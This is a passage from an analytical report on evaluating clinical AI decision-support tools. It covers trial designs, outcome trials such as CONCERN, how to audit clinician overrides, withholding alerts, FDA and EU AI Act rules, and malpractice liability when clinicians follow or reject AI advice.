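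Some contamination can be worth accepting to avoid that. If control patients received a quarter of the alert's benefit through what nurses had learned, a patient-level trial would need about 4,200 patients in each group. It would probably still detect the benefit, but would estimate it at 12 deteriorations prevented per 1,000 patients instead of the true 16. A hospital cannot count on the estimate being too low, however, because contamination through lost vigilance raises it.

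A stepped-wedge trial suits a hospital group that intends to introduce the tool everywhere. All sites start without the tool and adopt it at randomly chosen times, and the analysis compares each site with its own past and with sites that have not yet adopted it. Fosset and colleagues cite a trial by Manz and colleagues in which predictions of death, combined with behavioural nudges, led clinicians to talk with more high-risk cancer patients about their goals for care. No site stops using the tool once it has started, so staff can't bring what they learned from it into a later control period at the same site, but staff who rotate can still bring it to sites that have not yet adopted the tool.

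Fosset and colleagues object that a model may be out of date by the time a conventional trial ends. They favour adaptive trials, which can add a new version of the model as another group. The risk of outdated results is serious for a model that changes every few months, but much less so for one like Scotland's SPARRA, whose third version ran for a decade without an update.

### Two tools tested on patients' outcomes

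The most favourable recent result comes from CONCERN, an early warning system that infers how worried nurses are from patterns in their record-keeping, such as extra observations and notes. It shows every patient's risk to the whole care team as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, without interrupting anyone. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems to show the icon or not (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025 (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*).

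Across 60,893 hospital stays, the rate of counted deaths was 0.55% in the units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others. NEJM Journal Watch expresses this as one death avoided for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower in the CONCERN units (hazard ratio 0.644, confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more frequent there, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as a sign that staff acted earlier.

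Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only if it was the patient's first recorded event, so if a patient was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there, the death was not counted. The adjusted ratios amount to roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 extra transfers. The counting rule could explain part of the reduction in deaths but probably not all of it, because nearly all of the extra transfers would have had to end in death. Patients also moved between units with and without the icon. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, even if staff elsewhere had already acted on the icon.

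*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that found no clear effect from a language model in the electronic record that reviewed clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, at 16 clinics to work with or without the model. They randomised by officer because they did not think that one person could switch between the two. They excluded 306 patients who had seen officers from both groups.

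Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the assisted group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the unassisted group (2.0%), but the adjusted odds ratio favours the model, at 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment accounts for the clinic and the officer, and the groups were badly unbalanced across clinics, with one clinic contributing 329 assisted patients and 24 unassisted ones. The interval runs from a large relative benefit to a slight harm, so the trial did not show a benefit or rule one out.

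Expert reviewers did rate the assisted officers' diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover with little treatment, so better decisions may barely change outcomes. The officers also often declined to follow the model's advice in full.

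Trials that randomise sites have also produced null results, as in TRICORDER's test of a stethoscope. HealthDay's *Clinical Decision Support System Does Not Improve CKD Outcomes* (2026) reports that a Chinese trial across 30 primary care centres found that decision support for chronic kidney disease changed neither doctors' behaviour nor the outcomes of 3,390 patients over six months. Specialists had trained the doctors in both groups, so the trial measured what the software added to that training.

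Comparisons without randomisation tend to be easier to run than randomised trials but provide weaker evidence that a tool caused an improvement. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports that mortality among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after they introduced Epic's deterioration index. The odds of death fell by 24% before risk adjustment and 18% after it, so measured differences between the patients explain some of the fall, and unmeasured ones may explain more. The scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study by Verma and colleagues in which mortality also appeared lower after a tool was introduced. When they added a comparison group, the estimate became imprecise and was compatible with no effect.

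### What to log, and how to audit overrides

An outcome trial can't show which decisions the tool improved unless the hospital also records those decisions. For each case, the log should contain:

- the recommendation, the software version and whether anyone opened it;
- the clinician's view beforehand, where feasible;
- the final decision, including partial acceptance;
- the reason for any override;
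- the time between seeing the recommendation and deciding;
- the treatment given and the outcome.

Hospitals can distinguish agreement from deference by recording the clinician's view before she sees the tool's recommendation. If a doctor accepts 90 of 100 recommendations but had already reached the same conclusion in 85 of those cases, the tool changed her mind at most five times. Recording a view every time would slow her down, so a hospital could ask for one in a random 5% of cases. The log should also include patients without alerts so that errors of omission can be counted.

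The override rate is the easiest figure to extract from such a log, but one of the least informative. In this invented example, two wards each receive 1,000 deterioration alerts, and an override means dismissing an alert.

| Group | Override rate | False alerts dismissed (d) | True alerts dismissed (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical ward | 50% | 490 of 850 (58%) | 10 of 150 (7%) |
| Surgical ward | 50% | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
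| Surgical ward, experienced nurses only | 50% | 175 of 250 (70%) | 75 of 250 (30%) |
| Surgical ward, new nurses only | 50% | 125 of 250 (50%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |

The medical nurses rarely dismiss an alert for a patient in danger but still make 360 needless visits, so they could override more alerts. The surgical nurses dismiss alerts for 200 deteriorating patients and should override fewer. If one missed patient counts as nine needless visits, the medical nurses' decisions are equivalent to 450 needless visits, compared with 850 if they answered every alert. For the surgical nurses, the figures are 2,000 and 500. A hospital-wide target for the override rate would therefore make one of the wards worse. The surgical ward's average also does not show that its new nurses' decisions are no better than chance.

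To estimate d and w, the hospital has to review accepted recommendations as well as overrides. It can take a random sample of each and ask clinicians who don't know what the nurse decided whether the recommendation was right, given what staff could have known at the time. Later outcomes are not enough, because successful treatment makes a true alert look false. If O is the number of overrides, A the number of acceptances, p the share of sampled overrides in which the tool was wrong, and q the same share among sampled acceptances, then for a yes-or-no recommendation

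d = O × p ÷ (O × p + A × q)

w = O × (1 − p) ÷ [O × (1 − p) + A × (1 − q)]

On the surgical ward, O and A are both 500, p is 60% and q is 40%, which reproduces the 60% and 40% in the table. The hospital should repeat the calculation for each combination of patient group and user experience, because comparing experienced and new nurses across the whole hospital could mislead if they look after different patients. If the sample for one group contains only 20 wrong recommendations and the nurses corrected half of them, the confidence interval for d runs from about 28% to 72%, so the hospital would have to collect more cases before judging anyone.

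Agweyu and colleagues carried out part of such an audit in Kenya. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partially in 573 and not at all in 232, so they did not fully follow at least 723 pieces of good advice. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. This figure suggests many harmful overrides, but it isn't a direct estimate of w, because it doesn't separate the officers' responses to good and bad advice or settle how to count partial acceptance. Reviewers working from the record may also miss good reasons that officers didn't write down. The sample contained only serious warnings, so the review could not detect mistakes that the model failed to flag.

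### Withholding alerts at random

A hospital can keep testing a tool in use by hiding a small random share of its alerts. Because the choice is random, the difference in outcomes between patients with visible and hidden alerts estimates the effect of showing an alert. The hospital can also use the patients with hidden alerts to estimate the tool's true positive predictive value (PPV) without the causal corrections that treated patients require, provided that earlier alerts have not changed their care. These patients' care also shows how well staff notice deterioration without an alert.

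The ethical objection is that the hospital would withhold a warning about a patient from her nurse. In the invented example, the hospital would have to hide about 320 alerts, of which 95 would be true, to measure the PPV to within 5 percentage points. If nurses would have answered 80% of the true alerts, and treatment works half of the time, about 38 patients would deteriorate because their alerts were hidden. Measuring the PPV only to within 10 points would reduce this to 9 or 10 patients.

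Whether it is acceptable to hide a tool's alerts from physicians depends largely on what is known about the tool's benefit. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in which a model used heart tracings to assess each patient's risk of death. As Topol explains in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the trial randomised individual patients at two Taiwanese hospitals to determine whether their physicians would get the alert. Mortality within 90 days was 17% lower with alerts. Before the trial, nobody could be sure that the alerts would help, and the control patients received ordinary care. Now that the result is known, similar hospitals would find it much harder to justify hiding the same alert.

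*Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* is the protocol for a trial of software that detects misplaced tubes and collapsed lungs. It waives patient consent on the ground that participants face no more risk than non-participants. Physicians on the control wards follow the usual diagnostic process and cannot see the software's output. The argument for the waiver is reasonable when the alternative is not having the software at all, but weaker if the software has already detected a collapsed lung and could easily display it.

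Some limits would make random withholding easier to defend. The hospital could withhold only alerts close to the threshold. By setting the threshold at 10%, it has judged a bedside review and no review equally good for a patient at exactly that risk. If the model is well calibrated, hiding the alert at that point causes no expected net loss by the hospital's own standard. The hospital could also show every alert above a higher risk level, keep the ordinary rules for calling the rapid-response team, tell patients about the practice and have an independent committee stop it if harm appears. The results would then apply only to patients near the threshold, who may benefit least from alerts.

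Evaluators can sometimes estimate an alert's effect without hiding any of the tool's output by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who are nearly alike. The scoping review describes a study by Gallo and colleagues that made this comparison for a deterioration alert and estimated that fewer patients near the threshold needed more intensive care when the alert fired.

### Rules for running and pausing the tool

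Fosset and colleagues distinguish monitoring the model's performance from monitoring patients' outcomes, because either can decline without the other. A model may stay accurate after staff have stopped acting on it, and staff may protect patients from a worsening model by overriding its errors. Since neither kind of monitoring establishes a cause, they want hospitals to agree in advance which signals should lead to a new trial.

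Somebody has to be responsible for reading those signals. Gaube and colleagues stress that organisations must assign people to oversight and train them. Fosset and colleagues propose a team of a clinician, a data scientist, a biostatistician, a regulatory specialist and a patient or community representative. A team that meets weekly can't deal with an alert that fails between meetings, so the hospital also needs a named owner, with a deputy, who can switch the tool off without asking permission. The owner should also know about planned changes to coding standards and record systems. Davis and colleagues note that such changes can break a model's inputs, and that a team that tracks them can repair the model beforehand.

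The hospital should set its thresholds for pausing the tool before it goes live, when nobody has a reason to defend a failing system. For the deterioration alert, the exchange rate implies that net benefit is zero at a PPV of 10%, so the alert should be off below that level. An investigation could start at 20%, before the loss becomes severe. Both figures must allow for patients who avoided deterioration because they were treated. If these patients are counted as false alarms, the hospital might switch off an effective alert. A rise in w calls for a different response, since pausing an accurate alert won't help nurses who dismiss it too readily. They may need training, more time or a better screen.

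A hospital can pause a tool for only some patients. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, a sepsis model loses calibration in patients aged 70 and over, and the hospital disables alerts for that group alone. Engineers find that a workflow change has altered when data reach the model. They recalibrate the model, check it for fairness and run it silently for seven days before switching the alerts back on.

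During those days, staff have to find the patients themselves, so a pause is safe only if they still can. Regular practice on past or simulated cases without the tool would maintain the skill and show whether it was fading, while current patients still had the tool's help. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, and the colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results on how quickly skill fades. A hospital could start with a session every few months and adjust the interval based on the results. It should also plan extra observation rounds for any pause, since staff who have worked with an alert for years may not immediately return to their old routine.

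Every update requires repeating some of the earlier tests. A seven-day silent run can show that the inputs arrive and that the number of alerts is plausible, but it is too short to measure accuracy well. If 250 patients passed through the invented hospital in that week, only 12 or 13 would deteriorate, and the estimated sensitivity could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The hospital should therefore also run the new version on its archived data from the original silent period. Cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong can go into the next planted-error test, because experienced users have the least reason to expect those mistakes.

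## Legal duties and liability when clinicians follow or override

In the United States, decision-support software may fall outside medical-device law if clinicians can check the basis for its advice. Its maker may then never have to show a regulator how accurate it is.

### When decision support counts as a device in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how it interprets the exemption. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

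1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

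FDA (2026) recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, the maker explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how it was developed and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the patient. In one of FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device because the radiologist can't tell which facts it took from the record or which of them led to the suggestion.

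Software that explains the basis of its advice can still be a device if the decision is urgent. FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of urgent advice, and that time pressure makes automation bias worse. It therefore lists sepsis alarms as devices, along with software that checks hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for deterioration. The hypothetical deterioration alert would almost certainly be a device too, however clearly it showed the basis for its warnings. FDA may choose not to enforce device requirements for a calculator of long-term cardiovascular risk, but it would oversee the same calculator as a device if it predicted an event within 24 hours.

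FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. The 2022 version treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the third criterion, and the new version treats it as a reason to fail the fourth. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) presents the removal from the third criterion as an expansion of what software can do without becoming a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that FDA's approach to urgent decisions has not changed. Covington's reading is better, because software must meet every criterion to avoid being a device. FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

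The revision did loosen one rule. Software that recommends a single option instead of a list still fails the third criterion, but FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The fourth criterion covers much of what clinician control requires, because it requires that clinicians be given information, on the assumption that they have enough time and training to use it. But it does not cover their authority within the hospital. A software label could not have given Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient, the power to overrule a protocol.

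Because FDA does not review exempt software before sale, the exemption also makes the clinician the main safeguard against errors in the software's advice. A further problem is how to regulate models that hospitals build themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that Congress should neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

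### Approving updates in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets FDA approve future changes to device software, such as retraining, along with the original product. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

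The value of such a plan depends on the test an update must pass. A plan that required only higher standalone accuracy would allow update A from the earlier example, which lowered joint accuracy by introducing errors where clinicians trusted the tool. A manufacturer could prevent this by adding a limit on new errors in cases where clinicians rely on the tool, or a test with experienced users.

Users should at least know that the tool can change. The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans advised manufacturers to say in the labelling that updates may affect performance (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). A nurse would not learn from such a general warning where to look for the new mistakes.

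Language models are harder to fit into this system, partly because a device maker may build on a model that another company updates. In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a risk grid based on how far the software directs or takes an action and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. In its discussion paper, which is not even draft guidance, FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. FDA would then rely heavily on monitoring figures that become unreliable once clinicians act on the tool, so the monitoring would have to correct for treatment.

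### Oversight and accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for oversight and for accuracy in separate articles. Article 14 obliges the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
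- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This duty addresses the problem Hart faced more directly than the American exemption does.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, without setting a number, and requires the provider to state in the instructions the level of accuracy and the metrics used. For systems that keep learning after release, it also requires safeguards against biased outputs that feed back into later inputs. This provision should cover feedback loops such as retraining a mortality model on deaths that its own predictions helped to cause, if the hospital can trace which predictions changed care.

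Medical software usually comes under these articles through device law. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Most clinical decision-support software that qualifies as a device needs such an assessment, though some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not. For high-risk systems, the AI Act applies in addition to the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own rules on safety, clinical evidence and monitoring.

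The Digital Omnibus, an amending law the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the AI Act's requirements for these products by a year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the postponement covers the part of the Act containing Articles 14, 15 and 26. Until August 2028, a medical alert in Europe must comply with device law but not with these articles.

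An alert already on the market by that date must comply only if its design later changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave old models unchanged, which is harmless for a stable model such as Scotland's SPARRA but harmful for one that is losing accuracy. The details may change again, because Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission can limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law, and that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

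### Whether anyone has to prove that oversight works

Neither regime sets a minimum for the share of a tool's errors that clinicians must correct. The American exemption depends on whether the software is intended to enable clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation. FDA says that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether users can do this, but a clinician can pass such a test and still accept wrong advice on a busy shift. Article 14 likewise requires that people be able to oversee the system.

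Both wards in the earlier audit used the same alert, with the same right to dismiss it, so its maker would have submitted the same documents for both. Yet the surgical nurses' decisions did more harm than answering every alert would have.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 could support a stricter reading. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they distinguish three levels of success. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the system fails. At the middle level, the person detects the system's errors and decides whether to override them. At the highest level, the person and the system together perform better than either alone. A regulator who adopted this definition would ask for evidence from users and would have to decide which level a given tool needs.

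Other duties can produce some of that evidence. Device makers must show that their products are safe and perform as intended, and for some image-reading tools they do this by comparing clinicians with and without the software. These studies measure the combined accuracy of clinician and software, but they do not necessarily separate corrected errors from harmful overrides, and they cannot show how closely clinicians will check the tool two years later.

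### Who is liable in each of four cases

Regulators mostly evaluate the product, but a malpractice case concerns the care of one patient. In the United States, a patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to show that the care fell below the professional standard and that this caused an injury. It therefore matters less whether the AI was right than whether a competent clinician would have made the same decision. The patient may also sue the hospital over how it introduced the tool, or the manufacturer over a defect.

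In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) examined what this implies when the AI recommends standard care and when it recommends something unusual. The table divides their analysis into the four possible cases.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | No injury from the decision, so little to sue over | Liability is likely if the advice departed from standard care and unlikely if it matched it |
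| Clinician rejected it | Liability is likely if the advice matched standard care and unlikely if it departed from it | No injury from the decision, so little to sue over |

On this analysis, the law protects physicians who provide standard care, whatever the AI recommends. A physician who harms her patient by rejecting an unusual but correct recommendation is probably not liable. If she follows unusual advice, she takes a legal risk that she could have avoided, even if the tool is right far more often than the usual practice. Courts have decided few such cases, and the standard of care may change as more clinicians use AI.

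Courts do not hear about correct overrides, such as the decision not to give fluids to Hart's patient, so lawsuits punish bad overrides without rewarding good ones. A hospital needs an override log for its audits, but the log could also become evidence against a nurse because it would record the exact minute she dismissed a true alert.

A simple rule shows how blame can distort a choice between two options. Let F be the blame a clinician expects if she follows wrong advice, R the blame she expects if she rejects right advice, and p the chance, in her view, that the advice is right. She minimises her expected blame by following the advice when

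p > F ÷ (F + R)

If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice bring equal blame, a clinician who wants to minimize her expected blame follows advice that is more likely right than wrong, which also gives the most right decisions. If rejecting right advice brings three times as much blame as following wrong advice, she follows any advice with more than a 25% chance of being right. In 100 cases where that chance is 30%, she would follow the advice and be right 30 times instead of 70. If following wrong advice brings three times as much blame as rejecting right advice, she rejects any advice with less than a 75% chance of being right. In 100 cases where that chance is 70%, she would reject the advice and again be right 30 times instead of 70.

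### What mock jurors thought

Experiments with members of the public give some idea of how large F and R are. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults each read one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI recommended standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended non-standard care, participants did not show similar leniency toward physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Jurors may therefore be more tolerant of physicians who follow non-standard AI advice than the legal analysis suggests, and a physician who overrides such advice purely to protect herself from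 liability may gain little.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 participants read about a lawsuit over a brain bleed or a cancer that a radiologist had missed. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
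| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

Compared with using no AI, agreeing with a mistaken AI made no clear difference to how participants judged the radiologist, but they judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for rejecting a correct AI finding. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to help the radiologist. If a hospital records that its deterioration alert has a PPV of about 30%, that record would give some defence to a nurse who dismissed an alert after a proper check.

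In both experiments, participants read short scenarios and answered individually. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions and deliberate together, so the percentages are poor predictors of verdicts. They are better evidence of which decisions look careless to the public.

That pressure would push a clinician to accept positive findings. A nurse who sends the rapid-response team to all 135 patients with alerts may appear in an audit to have automation bias, even if she privately doubts most of the alerts. Training her to be more sceptical would not change her behaviour, but a rule that protects her when she checks the patient and records a reason for not calling the team might change it.

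When the tool gives the all-clear, the same fear can instead lead a cautious physician to override it and order a scan, because a needless scan rarely leads to a lawsuit and a missed bleed often does. If the all-clear was correct, this defensive override raises the harmful override rate, w, and exposes the patient to radiation and delay.

### The dispute over who should decide

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that clinicians must remain responsible for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at diagnosing from written cases and records, but they think choosing a treatment is different because it means deciding which risks a particular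 patient should take, and no answer is correct for everyone. Trials tend to leave out patients with several diseases or unusual goals, so good care often departs from the textbook answer, and someone must be accountable when it does.

They also think that responsibility improves the decision. A clinician who will answer for the result, and expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". They write that she really owns the decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome.

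One opposing argument is that a law requiring review will leave some patients worse off if review lowers accuracy, as it did when physicians edited the drafts of Google's g-AMIE system. Rajpurkar and Topol (2025), in *Beyond Assistance*, argue for giving AI and radiologists separate roles instead of having them work on every scan together. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that people often cannot do the checking these policies require, and that the policies can make a flawed system look safe. He wants institutions to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

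Parsons and Rodman have a good reply to part of this. Most of the evidence against review comes from diagnosis, where researchers can score an answer as right or wrong. A patient who declines chemotherapy to attend a wedding has not made an error, but a study that scored her physician against a guideline would record one. For decisions like hers, the claim that review "lowers accuracy" has no clear meaning until someone asks the patient what she wants.

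The reply applies to fewer cases than their conclusion does, though, because many treatment decisions leave little to weigh, such as renewing a blood-pressure drug for a patient who is stable and content with it. Their claim about stakes also has a weakness. A physician who will answer for the result may think harder about the patient, but the juror experiments suggest that she may also think about which decision will be easier to defend. And if ownership requires active reasoning, it becomes harder to sustain as the tool improves, because the physician gains less by checking it. A physician who signs everything would then take the blame without exercising the judgment that was supposed to justify it.

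Each side has a stronger case for a different kind of decision. When the disagreement is about a patient's goals, a person still needs to discuss them with her, however accurate the model is. When it is about a fact, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, mandatory review is justified only if it catches more errors than it causes. A clinician can be accountable for the overall plan without rereading every scan, just as physicians already are without rechecking every laboratory result.

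### Software that already acts without review

Regulators have authorised a few systems on these terms. In 2018, the FDA allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides whether to refer the patient, without a clinician interpreting the images. The task is narrow, and a positive result leads to an examination by a specialist.

Elsewhere, autonomous use has spread with little specific regulation. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with software that reads chest X-rays where no trained reader is available. They report that patients don't learn that software has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human check. If the software misses a case of tuberculosis, the patient may go home untreated and infect others.

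Brown and Yamoah want human override to be a structural requirement, along with consent that mentions the AI and explanations that patients can understand. They base this on the patient's right to know, to refuse and to seek review, which would still apply even if the software were more accurate than a radiologist. But programmes adopted the software because radiologists were scarce, and if every X-ray had to wait for one, some people might not be screened at all. Review on request, or for borderline scores, would protect more of that right with less risk that people go unscreened.

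Utah's prescription pilot goes further than screening. Under the terms the state announced in January 2026, software from the company Doctronic could renew existing prescriptions for a list of common drugs without a physician's approval. The state's permission does not determine whether the software is a device under federal law. The decision-support exemption covers advice to professionals, and Covington reports that FDA considers some autonomous systems devices and others not.

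At launch, physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software acted alone, which makes human review a temporary duty. Even if the physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If they caught only half of the errors, it could be as high as 2.4%.
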